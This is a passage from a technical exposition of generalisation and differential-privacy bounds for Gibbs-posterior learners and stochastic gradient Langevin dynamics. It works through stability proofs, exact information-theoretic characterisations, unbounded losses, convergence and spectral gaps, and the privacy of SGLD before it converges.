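4. Hoeffding's lemma limits the exponential average of any variable confined to an interval of length h. Applied to −R, it gives E e^(−R) ≤ e^(−E R + h²/8). If w comes from P_S, the left side is the average of P_S′(w)/P_S(w), which is 1, and E R is KL(P_S ‖ P_S′). With h = 2β/n, the KL divergence is therefore at most h²/8 = β²/(2n²).
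5. By Pinsker's inequality the TV distance is at most √(KL/2), which is β/(2n).

The learner is therefore uniformly stable with γ = β/(2n) for every loss between 0 and 1, and the expected generalisation gap is at most β/(2n). With n = 10,000 and β = 100, this bound is 0.005.

The first two steps are the privacy proof of the exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced for auctions in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*. The mechanism chooses among options with probabilities that rise exponentially with their quality. Here the options are models, and lower training error means higher quality. Steps 3 and 4 follow *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism* (2021), where Rogers and Steinke note that a generic ε-DP learner can have log-ratios anywhere between −ε and ε, an interval twice as long as the one in step 3. For small ε, this makes the generic limit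 on the KL divergence four times as large and the limit on the TV distance twice as large.

In the three-model example, suppose n = 100 and one replacement raises the error of a to 0.11 and lowers that of b to 0.19. At β = 10, the probability of a falls from 0.721 to 0.680, and the probability of b rises from 0.265 to 0.306. The TV distance is 0.041, below its limit of 0.05, and the KL divergence is 0.0040, below its limit of 0.005.

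There is little slack left in these constants. Consider two models with equal prior probabilities whose errors, 0.10 and 0.11, trade places when one of 100 examples changes. At β = 100 the better model has probability 0.731 before the change and 0.269 after it. The TV distance is 0.462, or tanh(β/(2n)), which is the largest value that an interval of length 2β/n permits. The simpler formula β/(2n) gives 0.5. For the KL divergence, Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, computed the exact worst case for log-ratios confined to an interval of length h:

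h/(e^h − 1) + log((e^h − 1)/h) − 1.

At h = 1, where β = n/2, the exact value is 0.123, compared with 0.125 from h²/8. The difference matters only for much larger β. At h = 8, the exact value is 4.9, while h²/8 gives 8.

Writing the draw as noisy selection also shows why it is stable. Rogers and Steinke point out that, for a finite set of models with equal prior probabilities, adding independent Gumbel noise to each model's error and returning the model with the lowest noisy error gives exactly the same distribution. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β. Replacing an example shifts each error by at most 1/n, so the choice rarely changes if β is much smaller than n. The noise also reduces accuracy, because with k models the average training error can exceed the lowest one by up to (log k)/β. A later section covers how to choose β given this trade-off.

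### Why earlier constants differed

Xu and Raginsky first bound the gap for the Gibbs posterior by √(β/n), which is 0.1 for n = 10,000 and β = 100, twenty times the limit above. The posterior is (2β/n, 0)-differentially private, so replacing all n examples one at a time changes the log-density by at most 2β. Hence I(S;W) ≤ 2β, and their general theorem then gives √(β/n). They also quote a smaller bound, β/(2n), which *Information-theoretic analysis of stability and bias of learning algorithms* (2016) proved using Hoeffding's lemma.

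The weaker result comes from the first argument's loose bound on I(S;W), not from the mutual-information theorem. As in the previous section, I(S;W) is at most n times the largest KL divergence between neighbours, so here it is at most n·β²/(2n²) = β²/(2n). For the same n and β, this bound is 0.5, whereas the first argument's is 200. Putting 0.5 into √(I(S;W)/(2n)) gives 0.005 again.

All of these are bounds on an average. For the single model that a user draws, the formula gives a weaker bound. Since L_S(w) lies in [0,1], P_S(w) is never more than e^β times π(w), and a draw from π is independent of the data. The previous section's argument for pure DP then shows that, except with probability ρ over the data and the draw, the gap is at most √((β + log(1/ρ))/(2n)). With n = 10,000, β = 100 and ρ = 0.05, the bound is 0.072.

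### The gap as an exact amount of information

In 2021 Aminian, Bu and colleagues, in *An Exact Characterization of the Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, replaced the inequality with an equation. Besides I(S;W), the equation contains the lautum information L(S;W) ("mutual" spelled backwards), which is the same KL divergence taken in the other direction, from the independent distribution to the joint one. The theorem is

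expected gap = (I(S;W) + L(S;W)) / β.

The sum in the numerator is the symmetrised KL information. The proof compares the average of log P_S(W) under the joint distribution with its average under the independent one.

1. The first average minus the second equals I(S;W) + L(S;W). This follows from the two definitions, because the log-probability of W averaged over data sets has the same expectation in both cases.
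2. By the Gibbs formula, log P_S(W) = log π(W) − β·L_S(W) − log V(S). The first term depends only on W and the last only on S. Their averages are the same under both distributions, so they cancel.
3. What remains is β times a difference between two averages of L_S(W). Under independence this average is the expected true error, since W was not trained on S. Under the joint distribution it is the expected training error.

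We can compare the equation with the bound by computing both for 100 tosses of a fair coin. The two models are "always heads" and "always tails", and the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction. With equal prior probabilities and β = 10, the mutual information is about 0.094 and the lautum information about 0.113. Dividing their sum by 10 gives an expected gap of 0.021, while the bound β/(2n) is 0.05. At β = 100 the bound is 0.5, but the gap is only 0.039. Even always picking the model with fewer errors gives a gap of only 0.040.

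The equation adds several facts that an upper bound cannot supply. The expected gap of a Gibbs posterior is never negative, since both kinds of information are at least zero. The gap is zero only if the model is independent of the data. And because I(S;W) is at most β times the gap, any bound on the gap in terms of I(S;W) can be solved for the gap itself. Xu and Raginsky's theorem bounds it by √(2σ²·I(S;W)/n) for σ-subgaussian losses. Squaring this and substituting β × gap for I(S;W) gives

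expected gap ≤ 2σ²β/n.

For a loss in [0,1], σ is 1/2 and the bound is again β/(2n), but this derivation doesn't use privacy. If L(S;W) is known to be at least C times I(S;W), the bound shrinks by a factor of 1 + C. In the coin example C is about 1.2, which lowers the bound from 0.05 to 0.023.

The equation is less useful for certifying a particular model, because both kinds of information depend on the unknown data distribution. It requires that the learner draw exactly from P_S, that the prior be chosen independently of the data, and that the gap be measured with the same loss that appears in the exponent. The loss can be unbounded, and if "true error" means the average of L_S(w) over fresh data sets, the examples can also be dependent.

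Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016), in *On-Average KL-Privacy and its equivalence to Generalization for Max-Entropy Mechanisms*, had already found a related equation, which does use independence. For independent examples,

expected gap = (n/β) × E KL(P_S ‖ P_S′),

where S′ has one example replaced by a fresh draw. When one takes the average of the log-ratio, the two normalising constants cancel, because S and S′ have the same distribution. The remaining term is β/n times the loss on the fresh example minus the loss on the replaced one. Inserting the limit β²/(2n²) from step 4 gives β/(2n) without Pinsker's inequality.

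Wang and colleagues interpret the average KL divergence as a privacy loss for typical people in typical data sets, so for Gibbs posteriors a small average privacy loss is equivalent to a small generalisation gap. In their simulations of a noisy mean of 100 truncated Gaussian samples and of one-dimensional linear regression, the average KL divergence, suitably scaled, matched the measured gap. The ε of worst-case differential privacy was orders of magnitude larger than the average privacy loss. *Information-Theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (Aminian, Bu and colleagues, 2024) derives a symmetrised version of the same equation.

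### Losses with no upper limit

Neither squared error nor cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, has a maximum. One extreme example can therefore change the training error by any amount, so step 1 of the stability proof fails. *Privacy Guarantees in Posterior Sampling under Contamination* (2024) notes that the sensitivity, the largest change one example can cause, can be infinite when the parameter space is unbounded.

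The expected gap can still be small. Aminian and colleagues work out the case of estimating the mean of d-dimensional data with squared error. If each coordinate has variance s² and the prior is Gaussian with variance v, the gap is exactly

2d·v·s² / (n·(v + 1/(2β))).

For a very broad prior this is close to 2ds²/n, whatever the value of β. A draw from the Gibbs posterior is then the sample mean plus Gaussian noise, which is independent of the data and so raises the training error and the true error by the same amount. This learner is not ε-DP for any finite ε, because changing one example can move the sample mean arbitrarily far, but its gap still falls as 1/n.

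The bound 2σ²β/n above applies to subgaussian losses, but it needs only the lower-tail part of that condition, which limits how often a model's loss on a random example falls far below its average. Squared error in the mean-estimation problem meets this condition because it is never negative, even though its upper tail is too heavy to be subgaussian. *Distribution-Dependent Analysis of Gibbs-ERM Principle* (2019) instead assumes that the loss on any fixed example is σ-subgaussian when the model is drawn from the Gibbs posterior, and shows that the expected gap is then at most 4σ²β/n. The result also covers draws restricted to one region of the parameter space.

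Strong convexity can take the place of a bounded loss. Suppose the loss is m-strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at a rate of at least m in every direction, and its gradient has length at most G on the permitted set of models. The log-ratio between neighbours then changes slowly with w, and the Gibbs posterior is concentrated enough to keep the log-ratio near its average. *Differentially Private Sampling from Rashomon Sets, and the Universality of Langevin Diffusion* (2022) uses this to prove (ε,δ)-DP for losses that are also smooth. For ε below 1, the simplest form of the theorem allows β up to order ε²·m·n²/(G²·log(1/δ)). For small ε, the privacy parameter therefore grows with √β, rather than with β as in the bounded case.

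Wang and colleagues' equation gives a still simpler result for the gap. A log-Sobolev inequality limits a KL divergence by c/2 times the mean squared gradient of the log-ratio, where the constant c describes how concentrated the second distribution is. With a flat or Gaussian prior, strong convexity gives c ≤ 1/(βm). The gradient of the log-ratio has length at most 2βG/n, so the KL divergence is at most 2βG²/(mn²). Multiplying by n/β gives

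expected gap ≤ 2G²/(mn).

This bound does not depend on the inverse temperature β, so raising β does not weaken it. Strong convexity alone keeps the learner stable, as it does in Bousquet and Elisseeff's analysis of penalised methods.

Neural-network losses are not convex, so a common substitute for convexity is to assume that the loss is smooth and dissipative. Smoothness means that the gradient changes at a limited rate, so it grows at most in proportion to the size of w. Dissipativity means that far from the origin the gradient always has a component pointing outwards, so descent leads back in and large values of w are unlikely under the Gibbs posterior. If M is the mean squared length of the difference between the gradients on the two swapped examples, the same calculation gives an expected gap of at most c·β·M/(2n). This bound still falls as 1/n, but c can grow exponentially with β when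 the loss has separate deep minima, so it may be extremely large. The same constant controls how long Langevin dynamics takes to reach the Gibbs posterior.

When no formula for the sensitivity is available, *Pain-Free Random Differential Privacy with Sensitivity Sampling* (2017) estimates it by sampling. This gives a weaker guarantee, random differential privacy, which requires the privacy inequality to hold only for most data sets drawn from a distribution.

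### Sampling with one loss and evaluating with another

Classifiers are usually trained on cross-entropy, but users care about the share of wrong labels. The loss in the exponent then differs from the loss whose generalisation gap matters.

The stability proof still holds after this change, because its conclusion is about the distribution of models. If the loss in the exponent lies between 0 and B, the draw is (2βB/n, 0)-DP, and the expected gap is at most βB/(2n) for every evaluation loss in [0,1]. Cross-entropy satisfies the condition if the classifier never gives a label a probability below some floor. With a floor of 0.0001, B is about 9.2, so for n = 10,000 and β = 100 the expected gap in the 0-1 loss is at most 0.046.

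Aminian and colleagues' equation does not hold for an evaluation loss that differs from the sampling loss, because step 3 of its proof gives only the gap in the sampling loss. Even the sign can change. If the evaluation loss is 1 minus the sampling loss, its expected gap has the same size but is negative. An upper bound still holds. The equation gives I(S;W) ≤ β × (gap in the sampling loss), and Xu and Raginsky's theorem converts I(S;W) into a bound for any subgaussian evaluation loss. If the sampling and evaluation losses have subgaussian constants σ₁ and σ₂, the expected gap in the evaluation loss is at most 2σ₁σ₂β/n. For the 0-1 loss, σ₂ = 1/2 and the bound is σ₁β/n. The sampling loss can therefore be unbounded, as long as it fluctuates only moderately over random examples for every model.

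## Does SGLD inherit the Gibbs guarantee by converging to it?

The stability proofs for the Gibbs posterior P_S assume an exact draw from it. Nobody can sample directly from P_S for a neural network, because the normalising constant V(S) is an average over all possible weights. SGLD, which Welling and Teh proposed in 2011 for approximate Bayesian sampling, needs only gradients of the loss, which do not involve V(S). If a long enough run produces weights whose distribution is close to P_S, they should generalise almost as well as an exact draw.

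### The update and its limit

Each step of SGLD computes

W_(k+1) = W_k − η·g_k + √(2η/β)·ξ_k.

- W_k is the vector of weights after k steps, and η is the step size.
- g_k is the gradient of the average loss on a random minibatch. Its expected value is ∇L_S(W_k), the gradient of the training error.
- ξ_k is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, drawn afresh at every step.
- β is the inverse temperature. With η = 0.001 and β = 100, the noise moves each weight by about 0.0045 per step.

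The square root keeps the noise in proportion to the descent as the step size shrinks. Count time as t = kη, so that one unit of time takes 1/η steps. Over that unit the gradient terms add up to an amount that hardly depends on η. The variances of the Gaussian terms add up to (1/η)·(2η/β) = 2/β, which doesn't depend on η either. The random error in the minibatch gradient has a variance of order η² per step, so its total is of order η and vanishes. What remains is the Langevin diffusion

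dW = −∇L_S(W) dt + √(2/β) dB,

where B is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of adding independent Gaussian steps.

The Gibbs posterior is the stationary distribution of this diffusion, meaning that weights drawn from it still follow it at every later time. Let P be the density of the weights. Descent carries probability downhill at the rate P·∇L_S, and noise spreads it from dense regions to sparse ones at the rate ∇P/β. If P is proportional to e^(−β·L_S), then ∇P = −β·P·∇L_S, so the two flows cancel at every point. This density has no separate prior, but weight decay can supply a Gaussian one, since adding (κ/2)·|w|² to the loss multiplies the density by a Gaussian factor with variance 1/(βκ).

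A positive step size leaves a small bias however long the run is. For the one-dimensional loss w²/2 with exact gradients, the variance of the weight settles at 1/(β(1 − η/2)), while the Gibbs posterior has variance 1/β. With η = 0.1, the variance is about 5% too large.

### The theorem of Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky

*Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky, 2017) turns this limiting argument into a bound for a finite number of steps. The paper makes five assumptions about the loss ℓ(w, z), which may be non-convex and has no upper limit.

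- The loss is non-negative, and at w = 0 its value and gradient have limits that hold for every example.
- It is smooth, in the sense of the previous section.
- It is dissipative: the inner product of w and ∇ℓ(w, z) is at least m|w|² − b, for constants m > 0 and b ≥ 0.
- The mean squared error of the minibatch gradient grows at most quadratically with |w|. For minibatches of size s, sampled with replacement, it shrinks as 1/s.
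- The initial weights come from a distribution with light tails, such as a Gaussian with variance below 1/2.

Dissipativity is less restrictive than it looks, because weight decay can enforce it. If the original loss has gradients of length at most G, adding (κ/2)·|w|² makes it dissipative with m = κ/2 and b = G²/(2κ). Every point where the gradient of the regularised loss vanishes then lies within distance G/κ of the origin, though the loss can still have any number of local minima there.

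The theorem bounds the excess risk, which is the expected true error of the SGLD weights minus the lowest true error of any w. The proof splits the excess risk into three parts by introducing a draw W* from the Gibbs posterior.

| Part | Difference that it measures | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | True error of SGLD minus true error of W* | β(β+d)²/λ* × (s^(−1/4)·log(1/a) + a) |
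| Gibbs gap | True error of W* minus training error of W* | (β+d)²/(λ*n) |
| Cost of the temperature | Training error of W* minus lowest possible true error | d·log(β+1)/β |

Here d is the number of weights, a is the accuracy the user chooses, and λ* is the spectral gap, which measures how quickly the diffusion reaches the Gibbs posterior. SGLD needs on the order of β(d+β)/(λ*a⁴) steps, up to logarithmic factors, and a step size of at most (a/log(1/a))⁴.

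The proof measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance between paired weights over all ways of pairing draws from the two distributions. The TV distance is also defined through such pairings, as the smallest probability that the paired weights differ.

1. From SGLD to the diffusion. The KL divergence between the two distributions of weights grows at most linearly with the running time kη, at a rate of order η plus a term of order 1/s for minibatch error. An inequality due to Bolley and Villani converts this into a Wasserstein distance of order (s^(−1/4) + η^(1/4))·kη. Earlier bounds grew like e^(kη), which would have been useless for long runs.
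2. From the diffusion to the Gibbs posterior. The assumptions imply a log-Sobolev inequality for P_S, whose constant c is at most of order (β+d)/λ*. The KL divergence from the diffusion to P_S then shrinks like e^(−2t/(βc)), and the Wasserstein distance shrinks with it.
3. Choosing the parameters. Running for longer increases the distance in step 1 and reduces the distance in step 2. So the proof first fixes a running time t = βc·log(1/a), long enough for step 2, and then takes η small enough for step 1.
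4. Stability of the Gibbs posterior. The log-Sobolev calculation from the previous section limits the KL divergence between P_S and P_S′, and hence their Wasserstein distance. For a smooth loss this gives uniform stability with γ of order (β+d)·c/n. Inserting the bound on c gives (β+d)²/(λ*n).

The stability term does not depend on the number of steps, whereas Hardt and colleagues' bounds for convex and non-convex losses both get worse as training continues. Raginsky and colleagues point out that, under their assumptions, non-convexity need not reduce stability in the long run. They also note that bounding only the generalisation gap of SGLD requires the sampling error and the Gibbs gap, but not the temperature term.

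These bounds are very weak numerically. The minibatch term does not shrink with the step size, so the authors suggest minibatches of at least 1/η examples. For a = 0.1 that means about 280,000 examples per minibatch, and the bound then multiplies a by β(β+d)²/λ*. For a single valley with curvature 1, λ* equals β. With a million weights, β = 100 and all hidden constants set to 1, the bound on the Gibbs gap then falls below 1 only when n exceeds 10¹⁰. The β/(2n) bound from the previous section does not depend on d, but it requires a loss that is bounded above.

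### The spectral gap and a loss with two valleys

The spectral gap λ* is the smallest value, over all data sets and all functions g whose average under P_S is zero, of

E|∇g(w)|² / E g(w)², with w drawn from P_S.

The spectral gap λ* is small if some function varies a lot across the distribution but has a small gradient almost everywhere the distribution puts its mass. The diffusion's dependence on its starting point decays in a time of order β/λ*. *Spectral Gap Bounds for Langevin Dynamics in Mixed Spherical Spin Glasses* (2026) describes an exponentially small gap as the mathematical form of trapping in wells.

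Suppose a model has one weight w, between −2 and 2, and training error L_S(w) = 0.1·(1 − w²)². The error has minima at −1 and +1, separated by a barrier of height h = 0.1 at 0. Let g be a function that equals −1 to the left of a narrow interval around 0 and +1 to the right, and rises from −1 to +1 within it. The average of g² under the Gibbs distribution is close to 1. The gradient of g is non-zero only in the interval, where the Gibbs density is about e^(−βh) times its value at the minima. So λ* is at most of order e^(−βh), up to factors polynomial in β.

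The Eyring–Kramers formula, the standard estimate for the expected time to cross from one valley to the other, gives about 1.1·e^(βh)/h. The table uses η = 0.001, and its last column assumes n = 10,000 and a loss in [0,1] on every example.

| β | Expected steps to cross the ridge | Gibbs limit on the gap, β/(2n) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 million | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 245 million | 0.005 |
| 200 | 5.4 trillion | 0.01 |

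Doubling β from 100 to 200 doubles the bound on the Gibbs posterior's generalisation gap and multiplies the waiting time by 22,000. For a Bayesian posterior, where β = n, a ridge of height 0.01 would contribute a factor of e¹⁰⁰ to the waiting time at n = 10,000. Raginsky and colleagues note that an exponential dependence on β is unavoidable when there are several minima.

The dimension can also make the gap exponentially small, even without a ridge. Suppose two flat-bottomed valleys of radius 1 meet in a passage of radius 1/2 at the same height. In d dimensions the cross-section of the passage is 2^(−(d−1)) times that of a valley, so for d = 100 the diffusion almost never finds it. Ridges also become a problem in high dimension, because the temperature adds little to the loss only if β is well above d, and then e^(βh) is at least e^(dh). *Mechanisms for Quantum Advantage in Global Optimization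 of Nonconvex Functions* (2025) constructs a family of losses on which Langevin methods with a fixed step size need a number of steps exponential in d to get near the global minimum.

Under the five assumptions alone, Raginsky and colleagues can prove only that 1/λ* is at most exponential in β + d. They call this estimate very conservative and suggest smoothing the loss with Gaussian noise, which is similar to Entropy-SGD. Smoothing removes d from the exponent, but the exponent still grows with β.

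### What closeness to the Gibbs posterior carries over

If two distributions over weights are close in Wasserstein distance, a smooth loss has similar expected values under both, because their weights can be paired so that the weights in each pair are typically close and have similar losses. The difference in expected loss is at most the Wasserstein distance times a typical gradient length. The proof uses this bound to show that the true errors are close when the weight distributions are.

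Closeness in parameters is not enough when the loss jumps. If one classifier answers "cat" when a score exceeds 0.500 and another does so when it exceeds 0.501, their thresholds are only 0.001 apart, but their 0-1 losses differ by 1 on a photograph with a score of 0.5005.

Being close to the Gibbs posterior in Wasserstein distance is also not enough for privacy or uniform generalisation. Like the learner in the earlier comparison of stability conditions, a learner could draw weights from the Gibbs posterior and then encode the training set in their low-order digits. Its Wasserstein distance from the Gibbs posterior would be tiny, but J would be 1 and no useful privacy guarantee would hold.

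A bound for a single draw from the Gibbs posterior only partly carries over to a sampler that is close to it in Wasserstein distance. Suppose the sampler agrees with a Gibbs draw in all but one run in 10,000, and in that run it returns a memorising model at distance 1 from the Gibbs draw. The 2-Wasserstein distance is then at most √0.0001 = 0.01. Even if the bound fails for the Gibbs draw with probability at most one in a million, it can still fail for the sampler about once in 10,000 runs. For a smooth loss and a larger failure probability, such as 5%, a slightly weaker bound still holds for the sampler.

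These guarantees do carry over when the sampler is close to the Gibbs posterior in TV distance. If every event's probability under the sampler is within τ of its probability under the Gibbs posterior, the failure probability of a single-draw bound rises by at most τ. Bertazzi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms*, prove that if the target distribution is (ε,δ)-DP and the sampler is within τ of it on every data set, the sampler is (ε, δ + τ(e^ε + 1))-DP. The extra term comes from replacing the sampler's probabilities with the target's in the DP inequality, which adds an error of at most τ on the left side and e^ε·τ on the right.

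With n = 10,000, β = 100 and a loss in [0,1], the Gibbs posterior is (0.02, 0)-DP. A sampler with τ = 0.001 is only guaranteed to be (0.02, 0.002)-DP, a condition that a learner publishing 20 random training examples also meets. So τ has to be far below 1/n for the privacy guarantee to be meaningful.

Raginsky and colleagues could also have stated their result in TV distance, since steps 1 and 2 both start from KL divergences, which Pinsker's inequality converts to bounds on TV distance. They use the Wasserstein distance because TV distance does not control the expected value of an unbounded loss. With either distance, SGLD has to run long enough to converge.

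### A private posterior and a sampler that is not private

Heller and Fetaya (2021), in *Can Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Provide Differential Privacy for Deep Learning?*, studied privacy before SGLD converges. Earlier analyses covered the first few steps, where the added noise hides each gradient, and the end of a run, where the posterior's own privacy applies. Heller and Fetaya proved that between these two stages the privacy loss can be arbitrarily large, however private the posterior is.

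The example is Bayesian linear regression with one weight θ, the slope in y = θx + noise, and a Gaussian prior on θ. In the first data set, all the data points are identical and lie on a line of very large slope. The neighbouring data set moves one of them along that line to half its x value. Both data sets lie exactly on the same line, so the two posteriors nearly coincide. SGLD processes the points one at a time in a fixed order, and θ has a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians after each step, so the privacy loss can be computed.

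On both data sets, the distribution of θ moves from the prior towards the true slope. It lags slightly on the neighbouring data set because one gradient in every pass is smaller.

- At the start, the wide spread of the prior hides the lag.
- At the end, both runs have arrived and the lag has almost closed.
- In between, the spread has already shrunk to about 1/√n while the lag is still several times larger than that.

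With n = 17,864,389, one draw from the posterior is (0.5, 0.001)-DP, but SGLD after 48 passes through the data is not (38, 0.001)-DP.

The example shows a failure of privacy but not of generalisation. A probability ratio of e³⁸ requires the two centres to be eight or nine standard deviations apart. Each standard deviation is below 0.0002, so the two fitted slopes differ by less than 0.002, while the slope itself is far larger than n. The two slopes therefore give almost the same predictions. The setting is also artificial because the data must lie close to a line known in advance, although Heller and Fetaya show that a private test of the data can replace this restriction.

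They also attacked a small neural network, LeNet5, trained with SGLD on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They replaced one training image with an altered one that models misclassify unless trained on it, then trained a linear classifier to predict which of the two data sets a network had been trained on. The attack succeeded often enough to give a lower bound on ε. Clipping the gradients stopped the attack, but lowered accuracy by 8% and changed the distribution that the algorithm samples from.

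Bounded gradients remove the specific failure in the regression example. Bertazzi and colleagues prove a privacy guarantee for the final weights of SGLD that does not grow with the number of steps, for a non-convex loss made of a strongly convex penalty and a data-dependent part with bounded gradients. But the guarantee does not improve with n. With β = 100, all the other constants equal to 1 and a very small step size, it gives ε of about 800 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which is no practical protection.

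### Faster samplers and the factor that remains

Since 2024 researchers have greatly reduced the number of gradient evaluations needed for sampling, mostly by replacing plain Langevin steps with more elaborate algorithms. They measure how hard a target distribution is to sample by κ, the product of the largest curvature of β·L_S and the log-Sobolev constant c.

The dependence on dimension has nearly disappeared. *High-accuracy simulation of Picard HMC, part I* (2026) introduces a sampler whose complexity grows as d^(1/5). According to *Subpolynomial-Query Proximal Sampling Beyond Log-Concavity* (2026), OpenAI then showed that for potentials with curvature between 1 and 2 and a known minimum, the number of queries needed to reach a TV distance of 0.1 grows more slowly than any power of d. The same paper extends subpolynomial growth to smooth targets that satisfy only a log-Sobolev inequality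 or a Poincaré inequality (a positive spectral gap). The dependence on accuracy has also improved, from 1/a⁴ to a power of log(1/τ), so reaching a TV distance far below 1/n no longer adds much computation.

The factor κ cannot be removed for this class of targets. Zhou and Suzuki (2026), in *Towards the Query Complexity of Sampling under Strong Log-Concavity and Log-Sobolev Inequalities*, prove that every sampler needs at least order κ gradient evaluations on some target in the class, even if it knows the minimum and starts from a distribution close to the target. Their hard targets put a constant fraction of the probability in a small range of directions, which a sampler making few evaluations will miss. For the two-valley loss, κ is at least about 500,000 at β = 100 and 10¹⁰ at β = 200, so a guarantee that depends only on κ must allow for that many evaluations.

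Naldi, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Langevin for Nonconvex Optimization*, calculate that the 2017 argument of Raginsky and colleagues needs a number of plain Langevin steps proportional to c⁵, where c is the exponential factor, to bring the expected loss near its minimum. Under the same assumptions, they reduce this to c² by going directly from KL divergence to expected loss, without the Wasserstein distance. If c is 22,000, that is about 10¹³ times fewer steps. These figures are for exact gradients. With minibatch gradients, *Optimization, Isoperimetric Inequalities, and Sampling via Lyapunov Potentials* (2024) quotes an amount of computation proportional to c³/τ² for a TV distance of τ, so reducing τ to 1/n multiplies the computation by n².

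Chen, Sekhari and Sridharan (2024), in *Langevin Dynamics*, prove that SGLD reaches low loss without first showing that it samples from the Gibbs posterior. Their result helps with optimisation but does not establish stability, because the stability in Raginsky and colleagues' argument comes from the Gibbs posterior.

Without a log-Sobolev or similar inequality, the worst case is hopeless. He and Zhang (2025), in *On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions*, assume only that the target is smooth and has a bounded second moment, and show that every algorithm needs a number of evaluations exponential in d on some such target. Extra structure can help:

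- Chak (2024), in *On theoretical guarantees and a blessing of dimensionality for nonconvex sampling*, gets polynomial cost if all the non-convexity lies in a ball of radius below a constant times √d. Above a larger multiple of √d, the cost is exponential in general.
- He (2025), in *Improved sampling algorithms and functional inequalities for non-log-concave distributions*, gets an exponential improvement if the target stays smooth while one gradually mixes it with Gaussian noise.
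- *Langevin Monte-Carlo Provably Learns Depth Two Neural Nets at Any Size* (2025) shows that networks with one hidden layer satisfy a Poincaré inequality, whatever their width and data, if the weight decay exceeds a threshold that grows with the size of the inputs and the output weights.

None of this gives a usable value of λ* for a deep network with millions of weights, trained at a temperature low enough to fit its data. A steady training error doesn't show that the chain has converged either, since a chain stuck in one valley can have one too. Such a chain may still generalise well, but a proof of that has to use the noise in the individual steps.

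## What does the added noise guarantee while SGLD is still running?

The Gibbs argument covers SGLD only once a run has nearly converged to the Gibbs posterior. But every step adds Gaussian noise, so the next weights depend only slightly on any one training example. The sum of these small dependences bounds the generalisation gap after any number of steps, without assumptions about convergence or the spectral gap. The simplest version of this bound grows with training time.

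### How much one noisy step reveals

Take two Gaussian distributions with the same variance σ² in every coordinate and with means m and m′. At a point x, the logarithm of the ratio of their densities is (|x − m′|² − |x − m|²)/(2σ²). If x comes from the first distribution, then x = m + σξ with ξ standard Gaussian, and the log-ratio becomes (|m − m′|² + 2σ·ξ·(m − m′))/(2σ²). The term with ξ averages to zero, so

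KL = |m − m′|²/(2σ²).

Suppose SGLD uses full gradients and the gradient of the loss on any one example has length at most G. We take one step on S and one on a neighbour S′, starting from the same weights.

1. The two average gradients differ by at most 2G/n, so the means of the new weights differ by at most 2ηG/n.
2. The noise has variance 2η/β, so the KL divergence between the two steps is at most ηβG²/n².
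3. The density of a whole sequence of weights is a product of one-step densities, so its log-ratio is a sum. The KL divergence between the two sequences is therefore the sum of the expected one-step terms, at most βG²T/n², where T is the number of steps times η.
4. Keeping only the last weights cannot increase the divergence. Pinsker's inequality then gives uniform stability with γ ≤ (G/n)·√(βT/2), for every loss between 0 and 1.

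With n = 10,000, β = 100, G = 1 and η = 0.001, each step adds at most 10⁻⁹ to the KL divergence. The bound on the average gap exceeds the Gibbs limit of 0.005 after 50,000 steps and reaches 0.007 after 100,000. In the two-valley example from the previous section, a run needs about 245 million steps to cross the ridge, and by then a bound with G = 1 has reached 0.35. Steps 1 to 3 of the derivation cover the whole sequence of iterates, so the same bound holds if the user keeps the checkpoint with the lowest training error or averages several checkpoints.

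*Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning* obtained this rate in 2017, with a constant twice as large in the continuous-time version. The paper also explains why a non-convex loss does not weaken the guarantee. Hardt and colleagues track the distance between the weights of two runs. If both runs are close to a ridge, a small shift can send them into different valleys, and the distance grows enormously. By contrast, applying the same map to two distributions never increases their KL divergence, however much the map stretches distances. A noisy run near the ridge can enter either valley, with nearly the same probabilities on S and S′.

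Minibatches make the argument harder. With one example per step, the changed example is drawn with probability only 1/n, but when drawn it shifts the mean by up to 2ηG, n times as far as before. Averaging the KL divergence over the draw gives ηβG²/n per step, and the final bound is only of order G√(βT/n). The paper recovers the 1/n rate by treating each step as a mixture over the n examples, with only one component differing between S and S′. If the noise is wide enough for the components to overlap, the KL divergence between the mixtures is much smaller than this average, and is again of order ηβG²/n².

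The overlap requires ηβ(2G)² to be below about 1. With η = 0.001 and G = 1, this product is 0.4 at β = 100 but 40 at β = 10,000. When the noise is too weak, the proof can use only the 1/n chance of drawing the changed example, so each step can add as much as 1/n to the TV distance. For a constant step size, that bound is vacuous after one pass through the data. The theorem combines the two cases and suits schedules that start with a few large steps and then use smaller ones.

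### Replacing the worst-case gradient with measured ones

A neural network rarely has a useful value of G that holds for all weights, so most of the later work replaces G with gradients along the actual run.

The 2017 paper already does this in a PAC-Bayes bound, for training with weight decay of strength λ. Its prior π is the Gaussian with variance 1/(βλ) from which the run starts. Without data the weights would stay distributed as π forever. The data gradients push the distribution away from π, while noise and weight decay pull it back, and in continuous time

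KL(W_T ‖ π) ≤ (β/2) · ∫ e^(−λ(T−t)/2) · E|∇L_S(W_t)|² dt.

The gap is then of order √(KL/n), with high probability over the data. The contribution of early steps to the KL divergence shrinks over time, and late steps contribute little if their gradients are small. If gradients never exceed G, the KL divergence stays below βG²/λ at all times, so the bound on the gap does not grow forever, but it is still large. With β = 100, G = 1 and λ = 0.01, the limit on the KL divergence is 10,000, and for n = 10,000 the PAC-Bayes bound on the gap is 0.71.

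Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, bound the mutual information between the whole training set and the weights. Each step is a signal, the gradient, plus Gaussian noise, and the strength of the signal relative to the noise limits how much information gets through. Futami and Fujisawa (2023), in *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD*, restate the result for d weights as

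I(S;W) ≤ Σ (d/2)·log(1 + ηβG²/d),

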